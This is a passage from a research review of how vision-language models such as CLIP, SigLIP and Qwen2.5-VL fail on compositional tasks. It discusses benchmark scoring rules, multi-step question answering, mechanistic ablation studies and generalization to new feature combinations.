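Results like these led many researchers to describe CLIP and its relatives as bags of words. The argument has three premises:

1. The models fail when two captions use the same words in different roles.
2. Tests with such captions measure composition and nothing else.
3. The fault lies in the representation, meaning that the encoders' output doesn't record which attribute belongs to which object.

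How badly the models fail depends on the scoring rule. In the mug example, the model scored the photograph of grass in a mug higher with both captions, perhaps because its objects were easier to recognise. This preference was the only reason it failed the group score. Zhu and colleagues compare the total scores for the two possible ways of pairing the captions with the photographs. The correct pairing totals 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65 and the wrong one 0.33 + 0.26 = 0.59, so the model passes under their rule.

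They applied both rules to Winoground and to ColorSwap, a similar test about colours.

| Model | Winoground, group score | Winoground, best pairing | ColorSwap, group score | ColorSwap, best pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 16.7% | 50% | 16.7% | 50% |
| CLIP-B16 | 7.3% | 60.0% | 12.0% | 77.7% |
| SigLIP-B16 | 10.3% | 67.0% | 30.3% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 69.8% | 91.4% | 91.1% | 97.4% |

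The improvements look larger than they are because the chance level triples to 50%. CLIP's 60.0% on Winoground is only 10 points above chance. Still, a strict bag-of-words model could not beat chance under this rule, because it would give both captions the same score for any photograph and the two totals would always tie. A preference for one photograph or caption can't explain the result either, because it adds the same amount to both totals. SigLIP's 88.0% on ColorSwap is therefore good evidence that its scores contain some information about which colour goes with which object.

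The model may not be able to use that information in practice. The pairing rule relies on knowing that each caption belongs to exactly one of two photographs, and somebody asking about a single photograph has no second one to compare. The rule also makes comparisons with people unfair. Zhu and colleagues report that GPT-4.1's 91.4% exceeds the human score of 85.5%, but the people saw one photograph and one caption at a time and had to satisfy the stricter rule.

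Zhu and colleagues then let the models train themselves on the test. A model pairs the photographs with captions, fine-tunes on the pairings it is most confident about, and repeats the process with a lower confidence threshold. This raised SigLIP-B16's score on Winoground from 67.0% to 72.5% without using the correct answers, though it required access to the test questions.

Winoground's swap tests measure more than composition. Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022), in *Why is Winoground Hard?*, went through all 400 examples and found only 171 without some other complication. In 38 examples, a crucial detail is tiny, blurred or otherwise hard to see, and CLIP's group score on those was zero. Others have unusual photographs or awkward captions, or need outside knowledge, such as that lizards are cold-blooded. Some don't test composition at all, because the swapped words belong to an idiom or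 a compound such as "banana split".

But the models also did badly on the 171 straightforward examples, so these complications explain only part of the failure. Diwan and colleagues also tested whether the overlap in wording caused it. They generated paraphrases of each caption, such as "a person who looks at a cat on a screen" for "a human viewing a cat on a screen", and let the models use them alongside the originals. CLIP's group score rose only from 9.50% to 9.75%. They concluded that the models probably struggle mainly to connect the text with the image, rather than to understand the text. The three models they tested are all old, and only CLIP is still widely used.

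### The encoder or the comparison

If the difficulty lies in connecting text and image, the encoders themselves may be partly innocent. Miranda and colleagues blame the single cosine similarity between the whole image and the whole caption. To test this, they left the encoders unchanged and replaced the comparison:

1. Cut the image into many overlapping crops.
2. Split the caption into phrases, such as "black cat" and "white dog", and keep the full caption as well.
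3. For each phrase, find the crop that matches it best.
4. Average those best matches.

With vᵢ for the vector of crop i and tⱼ for the vector of phrase j, the score for M phrases is

score = (1/M) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(vᵢ, tⱼ)

The BISCOR-CTRL test consists of computer-generated scenes in which two objects swap a colour, size or material, or two groups of objects differ in number. As in Winoground, each example has two images and two captions. Five dual encoders had average group scores between 1.4% and 8.5% with the usual comparison, and between 24.9% and 56.4% with the new one. CLIP's score on colours rose from 1.5% to 76.5%, but no model scored above about 20% on size or quantity. The test doesn't include relations such as "behind".

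This is weaker evidence about the encoders than it seems. A crop that shows only the black cat has no white dog to confuse it with, so the cropping does much of the binding for the model. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) tested a similar method and found that the crops were essential to the improvement.

A second experiment by Miranda and colleagues avoids that problem. They trained a small network to compare the whole image's patch vectors with the caption's word vectors, again without changing the encoders. CLIP's group score rose from 1.4% to 15.1%, and Perception Encoder's from 8.5% to 30.0%. The same network did no better than the usual comparison when it received only one vector for the image and one for the caption. Fine-tuning the whole model on the same photographs barely helped.

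So the patch vectors contain useful information that the usual comparison loses or doesn't use. But the small network may have learned part of the binding itself, and it still failed on at least 70% of the examples. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) makes a similar distinction in its title, where "cross-modally" means between image and text and "uni-modally" means within either one.

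Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, instead look for the fault inside CLIP's vision encoder. They showed it 500 simple drawings of coloured shapes and recorded the activity of 24,576 neurons, the individual units of the network. For each neuron, they took the 30 drawings that activated it most and counted the shapes, colours and positions in them. One neuron responded to circles, squares and the colour pink. Researchers call this sharing of neurons between features superposition, and it may make it hard for the network to distinguish those features.

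They also found that pairs of features sharing more neurons were closer together in CLIP's output and more often confused there. They describe the correlation as weak, but in their conclusion they call superposition "a key bottleneck" for binding. The confusion they measured was mistaking one feature for another, such as a circle for a square, and a model could avoid that mistake and still attach "red" to the wrong shape. Sharing neurons may even be harmless if the features differ in the other neurons they activate. The third premise of the bag-of-words argument remains unproven, and the experiments with patch vectors count against its strongest form.

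### Whole captions and their parts

In *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*, Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) tested an assumption common in discussions of composition, that models recognise the parts of a scene and fail only when combining them. They used COMPASS, which compares a caption with its parts. One of their captions, "There is a dark brown sofa in the living room. There is a ceiling", has five elements: three objects, one attribute and one relation.

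In the composed version of the test, the model has to choose the correct caption over five wrong ones, each with one element changed, such as "sofa" to "chair". In the decomposed version, it makes five choices, for example between "There is a sofa in the image" and "There is a chair in the image", and has to get all five right. The "integration gap" is the model's accuracy on the decomposed version minus its accuracy on the composed version.

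For captions with objects, attributes and relations, the gap between a model's performance on the parts and on the whole caption ranged from −5.7 to 5.3 percentage points across seven models. Some gaps were much larger for captions with only two of these elements, reaching 17.6 points for OpenCLIP on objects and relations. CE-CLIP, which was trained with hard negatives, did 20.3 points better on whole captions with objects and attributes than on their parts. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that having to combine the parts does hurt performance but explains only some of the failures.

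However, the comparison favours whole captions, because a random guesser would choose the right caption out of six about 17% of the time but get all five separate choices right only 3% of the time (1/2⁵). Whenever a model is partly guessing, the gap therefore understates how much combining lowers accuracy. The same bias might also explain some of the negative values.

The other main result doesn't depend on that comparison. Each additional attribute in a caption lowered the models' accuracy at spotting a wrong attribute by 2.4 to 4.1 points, while additional objects usually raised that accuracy or made little difference. Accuracy on objects also usually fell as a caption included more objects, and accuracy on relations usually fell as it included more relations.

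COMPASS provides little evidence about swapped roles, because each replacement is something that doesn't appear among the labels for that image. A model that merely lists what is present could reject it. For example, it could easily reject a sentence about a white sofa if nothing in the room is white. Models fail on COMPASS mostly because they don't keep an accurate list, and they do worse as the list grows.

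### Models that generate text

A text-generating VLM doesn't have to reduce the picture to one vector before it processes the question, so it could avoid the weakness that Miranda and colleagues identified. Two benchmarks from 2024, ConMe and MMComposition, test such models on compositional questions. VLMs generated ConMe's questions and helped select difficult ones. Selecting for difficulty is a good way to find weaknesses, but it can't show how often models fail on ordinary questions. Human annotators prepared MMComposition. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored lower on it than the best open model of the time.

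*Auto-Comp* (Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki, 2026) allows a more direct comparison because it tests 20 dual encoders and three text-generating models on the same task. An image generator produced pictures of two or three objects with particular colours or positions, and software discarded those that didn't match the description. The models had to pick the right caption over versions with the colours or objects swapped. A language model that saw only the captions did no better than chance on two objects (51.2%), so the wording didn't reveal the right caption.

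| Accuracy on swapped captions, white background | Colours, 2 objects | Colours, 3 objects | Positions, 2 objects | Positions, 3 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 16.7% | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| Best dual encoder in each column | 74.0% | 19.2% | 59.1% | 24.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 88.3% | 84.4% | 79.0% | 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 89.9% | 89.8% | 82.7% | 55.4% |
| InternVL3 14B | 90.3% | 82.5% | 83.2% | 51.5% |
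| People | 97.5% | 97.0% | 97.5% | 95.5% |

With three coloured objects, the dual encoders were barely better than chance, but the three text-generating models got more than 80% right. Those three are small open models, and two belong to families that already have newer versions, so these figures don't show what frontier models can do. Gemma 3 had an advantage, because Sbrolli and colleagues used it to check the colours and positions in the pictures and threw out any that failed.

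Sbrolli and colleagues also ran a harder version, the Confusion Benchmark, in which wrong captions can repeat a colour or an object, as in "a red cube and a red sphere". On images of three coloured objects against a white background, the text-generating models scored 31.6–39.8%. They attribute these low scores to a deeper weakness than confusing swapped colours. But the models had to choose from 729 captions instead of six, while the people who scored about 95% had at most 50 to choose from. By the formula in the paper, some captions counted as wrong are also true, such as "a blue sphere and a red cube" for a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere. If the test really contained these, some of the answers marked as errors were correct.

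The background also affects accuracy. When the same pairs of objects appeared in a realistic scene with a more natural caption, instead of on a white background, one of the largest dual encoders improved from 61.4% to 75.2% on positions but fell from 72.1% to 69.0% on colours. Sbrolli and colleagues suggest that a real scene offers clues about where things are, but that the other colours in it are distracting. Users' photographs are more like the realistic scenes, so a test on white backgrounds could underestimate or overestimate how well a model handles them.

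The results for dual encoders therefore apply only in part to text-generating models. Gemma 3's vision encoder comes from the SigLIP family, whose members scored no higher than 19.2% on three coloured objects when they had to compare one vector with another. Gemma 3, in which a language model reads the encoder's output, scored 84.4%. The information about colours must have survived the encoder, which fits the view that the comparison is the main cause of the errors. The results for positions are less encouraging. All three text-generating models got between 41% and 55% right with three objects on a white background, and these results can't show whether the encoder or the language model caused the errors.

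## Questions that need several steps

Answering "Is the object to the left of the red chair made of wood?" takes several steps in order. A model has to identify which chair is red, find the object to its left, and then check what that object is made of.

### Questions written as programs

Gupta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Fail?*, write this question as a short program:

select(red chair) → relate(to the left of) → verify(made of wood)

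Each step uses the previous step's result. "Select" returns the chair, "relate" returns the object to its left, and "verify" returns yes or no. The program runs on a scene graph, which lists the objects in a picture, their properties and the relations between them. A computer can therefore find the right answer from the scene graph without processing the picture.

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Li and colleagues, 2016) is a large test built this way, with about a million questions on 100,000 computer-generated images. Each image shows three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders in two sizes, two materials and eight colours. Software placed the objects, so the scene graphs are exact. The programs combine a few basic functions, which filter objects by a property, follow a relation, count, compare or look up a property. Some programs branch, such as the one for "Are there an equal number of large things and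 metal spheres?", which counts each group separately and then compares the counts.

GQA's programs work the same way on photographs. The program for the kitchen question from the start of this report selects the refrigerator, filters for white, relates it to the furniture on its right and queries that furniture's name. Most GQA questions need two or three steps. Hudson and Manning count 52% of GQA questions as compositional, compared with 3% in VQA v2.

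Programs let researchers see which operations models get wrong. The best model Johnson and colleagues tested correctly named an object's property 92% of the time when the question followed two spatial relations in a single chain. Accuracy fell to 74% when the relations lay on separate branches that the model had to combine. On yes/no questions about whether two objects shared a property, every model scored about 50%, no better than guessing. These models are long obsolete, but newer ones can still fail to combine facts they can read.

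### Why errors don't simply multiply

Suppose a model gets each step of a four-step question right 95% of the time. If its errors are independent and any error makes the final answer wrong, its accuracy is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. With ten steps, it would be about 60%.

The errors may not be independent, though. If they all fall on the same difficult pictures, the model gets all four steps right 95% of the time. If no two errors fall on the same question, it does so only 80% of the time. Independent errors give about 81%, which is close to the worst possible result.

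A model can make an error at one step and still answer correctly. Johnson and colleagues give the example "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" for a picture with two cubes, both brown. A model can ignore the cylinder, pick either cube and still be right. To measure how many steps a question needs, they removed steps from each question's program until they found the shortest version that gave the same answer for that picture, and they called its length the question's effective size. On questions about an object's properties, accuracy fell as the effective size grew but showed no relation to the full length of the program.

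Other shortcuts depend on position. A model asked about a purple cube in front of a yellow sphere may not need to compare their positions if only one purple cube is in the front half of the scene. In GQA, the best model did better on longer questions, perhaps because the extra words gave clues, but it did worse on questions with several steps than on one-step questions.

Shortcuts can thus make accuracy higher than the product of the step accuracies. Accuracy can also be lower than the product if a model performs a step well on its own but badly when it has to do all the steps at once.

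### Separate tests of reading and solving

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models*, measured how often this happens. They begin with the "task state", the visual information that is enough to answer a question, in a form that a program can check exactly. For example, one question asks which of two values in a line chart is larger. Its task state is the pair (37, 40), and the answer is "second". If z is the task state and q the question, the answer y is a fixed function of the two:

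y = φ(q, z)

They made 1,077 test questions from ChartQA, a collection of charts with their data tables, and 33,723 from CLEVR. Each question asks the model to compare two numbers, add them or find the difference between them. In ChartQA the numbers are values from the chart, and in CLEVR they are answers to two counting questions. The same model then takes three tests on each question:

- **Extract:** the model receives the image and the question, and reports only the task state.
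- **Solve:** the model receives the question and the correct task state without the image, and answers the question.
- **Direct:** the model receives the image and the question, and answers straight away.

A composition failure is a question on which the model passes Extract and Solve but fails Direct. Wang and colleagues use two measures:

composition failure share = composition failures ÷ all Direct errors

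composition failure rate = composition failures ÷ questions on which Extract and Solve both succeed

The share is the fraction of a model's mistakes that are of this kind, and the rate is how often the model fails when it has shown both abilities.

| Test and model | Extract | Solve | Direct | Failure share | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.1% | 86.8% | 63.5% | 40.2% | 20.5% |
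| ChartQA, Molmo2-O-7B | 75.5% | 94.3% | 58.0% | 65.5% | 38.2% |
| ChartQA, InternVL3.5-8B | 90.3% | 97.6% | 66.6% | 75.6% | 28.7% |
| ChartQA, MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 77.2% | 98.1% | 61.6% | 56.5% | 28.8% |
| CLEVR, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.3% | 94.5% | 37.5% | 46.1% | 54.2% |
| CLEVR, Molmo2-O-7B | 20.9% | 99.0% | 32.4% | 17.7% | 57.7% |

InternVL got 360 of the 1,077 ChartQA questions wrong in the Direct test. It had failed Extract on 76 of these, and had passed Extract but failed Solve on another 12. The remaining 272 were composition failures, which gives a share of 75.6% of the wrong answers. InternVL passed both Extract and Solve on 948 questions in all, so its rate of composition failure on those questions was 28.7% (272 ÷ 948). It also answered 41 questions correctly in the Direct test after failing Extract, Solve or both, so going through the task state isn't the only way to reach a right answer.

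The two measures can differ widely. Molmo's share on CLEVR is only 17.7% because it usually failed to extract the two counts. On the few questions where it passed both tests, it failed Direct more than half the time. Its Direct accuracy was higher than its Extract accuracy, which is possible because a model can identify the larger of two groups without counting either exactly.

Wang and colleagues checked whether the results depended on how they set up the tests. Rewording the prompts changed the failure rate by only a few points for the two models they tried. Adding the image to the Solve test barely lowered accuracy, so just having a picture present doesn't seem to stop the models from calculating.

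In a composition failure, the model may have had the right facts during the Direct test and failed to combine them, or it may have read the chart correctly in Extract and misread it in Direct. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their tests which facts the model recovered in the failed attempt. If all errors were random slips, InternVL would fail Direct on about 12% of the questions where it had passed the other tests (1 − 0.903 × 0.976). It actually failed 28.7% of them, a much higher share. But for Qwen on ChartQA, the same calculation gives 30%, more than the 20.5% observed. Errors tend to cluster on difficult questions, which makes random slips a less complete explanation, but some of these failures probably occur because the model reads the same chart differently on different attempts.

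The tests also covered harder tasks, such as calculations with three values and operations on sets of colours. Failure rates ranged from 45% to 96%, but some are based on very few questions. The 96% rate comes from 25 failures in 26 questions, and one of Molmo's rates comes from 2 failures in 4.

All four models are small and open. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) reports the accuracy of larger, company-hosted models on spatial and physical questions at five levels of reasoning. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 82.8% at the first level, which mainly requires direct observation, and 52.4% at the fourth. Claude Opus 5 fell from 80.2% to 47.3%. The harder levels add relations, measurement and multi-step composition, so the drops can't be attributed to extra steps alone. Without separate tests of reading and solving, it is also unclear how many of the errors were composition failures.

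### Writing the facts down first

The Direct prompt told models not to explain their reasoning or report intermediate values, so a model had to read two numbers and combine them before writing anything. The obvious remedy is to let it write the numbers down first.

Wang and colleagues call their version of this State Realization Tuning (SRT). They fine-tuned each model on examples that give the correct task state before the answer, such as "7, 3" and then "4" for a question about the difference between two counts. They trained a small set of weights added to the language model and left the original weights unchanged. For comparison, they also used ordinary fine-tuning, which trained the model on the same images and questions to write only the answer. Ordinary fine-tuning raises p(y | image, q), where q is the question and y is the answer, while SRT raises p(z, y | image, q), where z is the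 task state.

An SRT model has to produce its own task state when it answers a new question. The table compares the results with those of a method that needs no training. In that method, the original model extracts the task state in one call, then answers from the task state without the image in a second call.

| Test and model | Original, Direct | Two calls, no training | Ordinary fine-tuning | SRT |
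|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.5% | 75.1% | 85.1% | 91.7% |
| ChartQA, Molmo2-O-7B | 58.0% | 79.7% | 77.3% | 91.5% |
| ChartQA, InternVL3.5-8B | 66.6% | 90.7% | 87.7% | 94.0% |
| ChartQA, MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 61.6% | 82.1% | 72.8% | 86.0% |
| CLEVR, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.5% | – | 93.7% | 95.4% |
| CLEVR, Molmo2-O-7B | 32.4% | – | 87.7% | 92.0% |

Models trained with SRT scored 1.7 to 14.1 percentage points higher than those given ordinary fine-tuning. SRT also corrected 92.5–98.1% of the original models' composition failures. Ordinary fine-tuning corrected 58–82% of them on ChartQA and 94–95% on CLEVR. Much of the correction therefore came from practice on the same kinds of question. On CLEVR especially, the models learned to combine two counts without writing either down.

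The extra gain seems to come from writing the facts before the answer. When the researchers replaced the task state with a meaningless marker, accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. Placing the correct task state after the answer, too late for the model to use it in answering, also did worse than SRT in every case.

Most of SRT's mistakes began with a wrong task state. On ChartQA, over 99% of its answers followed from the state it had written. When the state was wrong, SRT still answered between 24% and 31% of the questions correctly, because misreading a value often doesn't change which of two values is larger.

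A single SRT model also handled all four harder kinds of task together. For Qwen, average accuracy rose from 70.2% with ordinary fine-tuning to 88.8% with SRT, and for Molmo it rose from 50.5% to 81.5%. But somebody had to decide in advance which facts each kind of question needed and supply correct examples. Wang and colleagues didn't test SRT on questions people asked naturally.

### Whether a prompt does as well

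A user can ask a model to work in steps without training it. Wang and colleagues tried a prompt that told the models to identify the two values first but report only the final answer, so the models couldn't write the values down. All four scored lower than in the Direct test. InternVL fell to 11.6%, mainly because 79% of its replies broke the required format. Early trials that asked for the values ran into problems with format and length, and the researchers dropped them. Their experiments therefore don't show whether ordinary step-by-step prompting would match SRT. The success of the two-call method suggests that writing the values down helps even without training, although SRT did better on all four models.

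*All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (Dai, Wang and Xie, 2026) tests a harder problem, using prompts that do let models write. Each picture shows up to eight cards, and each card lists an item's cost, weight, colour, type and compatible items. With four or more cards, the model must choose three items that fit within the budgets, satisfy rules about colour and type, and are all compatible. Gemma-3-27B read every card correctly when it saw them one at a time, but found a valid set in only 19.75% of the eight-card puzzles.

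Wang and colleagues would classify many of these errors as failures to solve. Even when given all the facts as text, Gemma-3-27B found a valid set only 33.5% of the time. Therefore, at most about 42% of its errors on the pictures could be composition failures, because the rest were on puzzles it also couldn't solve from text.

Asking models to copy out all the cards before choosing didn't help with eight cards. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 11.75% to 10.5%, and Gemma-3-12B's from 14% to 10.25%. Asking for explicit reasoning about every card and rule did help a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, whose accuracy on 195 puzzles rose from 5.6% to 48.2%, with 89 wrong answers becoming right and six right answers becoming wrong. The difference makes sense because a model that has copied the cards no longer needs to remember them but must still search for a valid combination. Adding two chart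 values, by contrast, takes little work once the values are written down.

*From Perception to Integration* (2026) compares four models' answers with and without explicit reasoning on pairs of images. Reasoning raised the proportion of pairs that each model got entirely right, but accuracy on single images fell for Gemma-4-12B. Developers can also train models to work in steps. In *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (2026), reinforcement learning rewards a model for generating its own sub-questions.

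Many frontier models now reason by default before they answer, so failure rates measured when models aren't allowed to write out steps probably overstate how often people would encounter this problem with those models. The rates are more relevant to small models that have to give quick, short answers.

### Looking for the failed step inside a model

Researchers can't tell from a model's answers alone what went wrong inside it when it failed. Gupta and colleagues tried to find out by interfering with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, while it answered 3,500 GQA questions. They sorted the questions into seven groups of 500 by operation, such as "select" or "relate". They used GQA's labels to locate the relevant object and identify the visual tokens that covered it.

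Each of the model's 36 layers has an attention part, which passes information between positions in the sequence, and a feed-forward part, a small network that processes each position separately. Gupta and colleagues made three kinds of change, one layer at a time:

1. In mean ablation, they replaced the vectors at the object's positions with the average of all the visual vectors. This removed information specific to the object.
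2. In attention knockout, they stopped the position where the answer begins from attending directly to the object's positions.
3. In feed-forward knockout, they set the output of the feed-forward network to zero, chiefly at the answer position.

After each change, they measured how much the correct answer had lost in log-probability:

Δ = log p(correct answer) − log p(correct answer after the change)

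A large Δ means the model depended on what the researchers removed. For each question, they took the largest Δ across the layers, then compared the questions the model had originally answered correctly with those it had got wrong. They expressed the difference as Cohen's d, the gap between the two groups' averages divided by their typical spread. A positive d means the removal did more damage on the correctly answered questions. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

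| Operation | Accuracy | d, object removed | d, attention blocked | d, feed-forward removed | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select | 60.4% | +0.75 | −0.19 | −0.80 | Grounding failure |
| Relate | 44.8% | −0.17 | −0.32 | −0.17 | Reasoning failure |
| Verify | 86.4% | +0.12 | +0.05 | −0.71 | Attribute extraction failure |
| Query | 67.4% | +0.15 | −0.02 | +0.33 | Attribute extraction failure |
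| Exist | 82.5% | +0.30 | −0.15 | −0.27 | Attribute extraction failure |
| Choose | 89.4% | +0.08 | +0.10 | −0.13 | Language-prior dominance |
| Filter | 90.0% | −0.01 | +0.07 | −0.06 | Language-prior dominance |

The labels describe four failure modes. In a grounding failure, the model doesn't properly use the relevant object. Removing the object hurt performance much more on "select" questions the model had answered correctly than on those it had answered incorrectly, which suggests that the model had relied on the object less when it was wrong.

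In a reasoning failure, the model finds the object but mishandles the relation. On "relate" questions, blocking attention to the object was more disruptive when the model answered incorrectly, especially in layers 28 to 35. Gupta and colleagues infer that the model keeps returning to the object's appearance instead of working out the relation.

In an attribute extraction failure, the model relies on the object for both its right and wrong answers, but sometimes fails to turn that information into the correct answer. Under language-prior dominance, the object has little effect on the model's answers, right or wrong, and its answers come mainly from prior expectations.

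To check the last label, they replaced the pictures with plain grey or random noise. The model kept 66.4% of its original accuracy on "filter" questions and 51.1% on "choose" questions, compared with 32.0% on "relate" questions. But "choose" questions offer two answers, as in "Is the chain black or yellow?", so guessing would get about half right. The model's accuracy on them fell from 89.4% to about 46%, so this check provides no evidence that expectations help it with "choose" questions.

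Only some of the patterns appeared in LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model with a CLIP vision encoder. The feed-forward effects for "query" and "exist" appeared in both models, with d values of +0.48 and −0.60 in LLaVA. None of the three changes had a significant effect on "select" or "relate", and the effects on the two language-prior operations were no longer uniformly weak. Gupta and colleagues suggest that LLaVA's visual tokens distinguish less clearly between objects, so removing one object's tokens takes away less information. That may be right, but the evidence for the grounding and reasoning labels currently comes from one model with 3 billion parameters.

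### From group differences to causes

If an intervention removes an object's vectors and the probability of the correct answer falls, the model was using something in those vectors. This doesn't show that the model answered other questions wrongly because it failed to use the vectors. Those questions may have involved smaller objects, worse labels or less familiar words, any of which could both cause an error and change the effect of the intervention.

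The groups also overlap heavily. If both have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, a d of 0.32 means that a randomly chosen wrong answer shows a larger effect than a randomly chosen correct one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Even a d of 0.80 gives only 71%. Individual mistakes therefore can't be diagnosed from these measurements. The pattern for "relate" is weak even as a description of the group. "Verify" and "query" share a label although their feed-forward effects go in opposite directions.

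Another difficulty is that different operations need different kinds of answer. "Verify" and "exist" questions take yes or no, "choose" questions take one of two words from the question, and "query" questions are open. Li and Li (2026), in *Uncovering Separable and Composable Skill Mechanisms in Vision-Language Models*, found that answer format can strongly affect this sort of analysis. They looked for attention heads, the units that carry out attention within a layer, that served one skill, such as counting or judging position. They measured the effect of disabling each set of heads and subtracted the effect of disabling random heads. Each set's score was its remaining effect on the intended skill minus its largest remaining effect on any other skill.

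In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, heads identified from questions with written-out options scored 40.1 on that format but only 6.7 when the options were letters or numbers. Some of those heads probably had more to do with producing a certain kind of answer than with the skill. Answer format could also partly explain the differences that Gupta and colleagues found between operations.

Earlier methods often picked heads that affected other skills as much as the intended one. Choosing the 20 heads with the largest effect on each skill gave an average score of −4.7. Li and Li's method, which compares effects across skills and answer formats, had average scores between 20 and 33 in three small open models. Skills therefore seem to be partly separate, but researchers have to test for this directly.

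They also tested whether the heads for two skills worked together on questions that needed both. Disabling both sets usually hurt performance more than disabling one set and an equal number of random heads. The average difference was between 3 and 8 points, however, and it was slightly negative for Qwen2.5-VL on questions about distance and size.

Repairing wrong answers would be stronger evidence than comparing them with right ones. Dai and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 99 pairs of four-card puzzles. For each pair, they altered one card in the original puzzle to make it look attractive without changing the solution. The model had solved every original but failed every altered version. They then copied the model's internal vectors from the original puzzle into its attempt at the altered one.

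Copying the vectors at the first layer fixed 96% of the answers, as expected, because this is nearly the same as swapping the puzzles. Copying them about two-thirds of the way through the model still fixed 88%, but copying them three layers later fixed only 3%. By then, the model's answer was largely determined. Vectors from an unrelated puzzle fixed none of the answers at the first layer and 2% at that later layer. Dai and colleagues caution that the last layer at which a repair works is not necessarily where the error began.

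## New combinations of familiar parts

Compositional generalization is success on new combinations of parts that were each seen in training. A person who is familiar with turquoise and refrigerators can recognise a turquoise refrigerator at first sight, but a model trained on images of white refrigerators and turquoise swimming pools may not.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, define the problem with a grid. If C₁ is the set of colours and C₂ the set of shapes, C₁ × C₂ contains every possible pair. Training covers some of the pairs, S_train, and the test covers the rest:

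S_test = (C₁ × C₂) \ S_train

Each colour and each shape must still appear somewhere in S_train. For example, eight colours and three shapes make 24 pairs. A model trained on 16 of these pairs generalizes compositionally if it can also name the colour and shape in the other eight.

This is different from answering a compositional question, which requires a model to combine several facts, however familiar the combination is. Suppose a model's training pictures included turquoise objects, pianos and refrigerators, but no turquoise refrigerator and no piano beside a refrigerator:

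| | Combination seen in training | Parts seen, but never together |
|---|---|---|
| One step | "What colour is the refrigerator?" (white) | "What colour is the refrigerator?" (turquoise) |
| Several steps | "What is the piece of furniture to the right of the white refrigerator?" (a chair) | "What is the piece of furniture to the right of the white refrigerator?" (a piano) |

The wording is the same across each row, so nobody can tell from a question alone whether it tests compositional generalization. That depends on the training data, which most companies keep secret. Researchers therefore often build small training sets that leave out certain combinations.

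Terms vary between papers. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) distinguishes new combinations of features, such as a blue square after examples of blue circles and red squares, from new sets of objects, such as three stacked blocks after examples of two. Most of the tests below concern new combinations of features, phrases or skills.

### Swapped colours and recombined phrases

Johnson and colleagues included a test of this kind, CoGenT, in their work on CLEVR. In the training pictures, all cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and all cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. In the test pictures, the two shapes swap colours. Spheres can be any of the eight colours in both sets, and the model sees every colour and shape in training.

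The best model's accuracy on questions about the colour of cubes and cylinders fell from 85% to 51% after the swap, while its accuracy on the colour of spheres hardly changed. When the questions asked whether cubes and cylinders were metal or rubber, accuracy fell only from 90% to 81%. The model had apparently learned to use shape as a clue to colour. *FiLM* (2017) describes the same bias in a later model, which learned that cubes are not cyan because this helped it fit the training data.

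The model generalized to some extent. If it had strictly followed the training pattern, it would have scored zero, because every correct answer after the swap was a colour that had never appeared on that shape in training.

CLOSURE, by Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues (2019), keeps CLEVR's pictures and changes the questions. CLEVR's questions include phrases such as "another cube that is the same size as the brown cube", and some questions compare two objects, but those comparisons never contain a "same size" phrase. CLOSURE puts such phrases into seven kinds of question where CLEVR never uses them.

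Models that had scored 97–99% on CLEVR did much worse on some of the seven tests. MAC, a neural network that processes a question in a series of steps, scored 99% on one test but only 64–77% on the other six. NS-VQA, which translates each question into a program and then runs it, scored above 95% on four tests but only 33%, 70% and 50% on the three whose questions contain "and" or "or". NS-VQA runs correct programs reliably, so its failures came mainly from mistranslating unfamiliar questions.

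Bahdanau and colleagues closed much of the gap by training the models further on 36 questions of each kind. NS-VQA then scored about 100% on all seven tests when the examples came with correct programs, and MAC scored between 81% and 99%. A few examples can therefore close a known gap, but developers can't collect examples of every combination in advance.

### Skills learned separately

In *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether newer models can combine whole skills. Their benchmark, ComPABench, has two basic tasks. In the area task, the model calculates areas from the dimensions written on coloured shapes. In the position task, it reports the position of the shape nearest to a target on a grid. In the combined task, it must give the total area of the target and its nearest neighbour.

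Each task has a version with pictures and a version that describes the same scene in words. The team trained two small open models, the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, on 4,000 examples of each basic task but never on the combined task. Each test had 500 questions.

The main comparison was between supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions and reinforcement learning, which gave the model eight attempts at each problem and rewarded correct answers in the required format.

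In one experiment, both models were trained on text and tested on pictures. After supervised fine-tuning, they scored above 99% on the position task in text but below 5% with pictures. Reinforcement learning raised the picture scores only to 6.2% and 5.2%. On the area task, the larger model reached 28.0% with pictures after reinforcement learning.

These results provide little evidence about compositional generalization in the strict sense, because the models probably lacked one of the necessary skills from the start. They were already very poor at the position task with pictures before training, and training on text gave them no practice in reading a grid. Text training was still useful as preparation for reinforcement learning on pictures. The smaller model's accuracy on the position task was 64.4% with text training first, compared with 49.6% without it.

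The other main experiment is a fairer test because it trained both basic skills in the same form as the combined task, either text or pictures.

| Accuracy on the combined task | Text, 3B | Text, 7B | Pictures, 3B | Pictures, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 49.4% | 46.4% | 5.8% | 13.0% |
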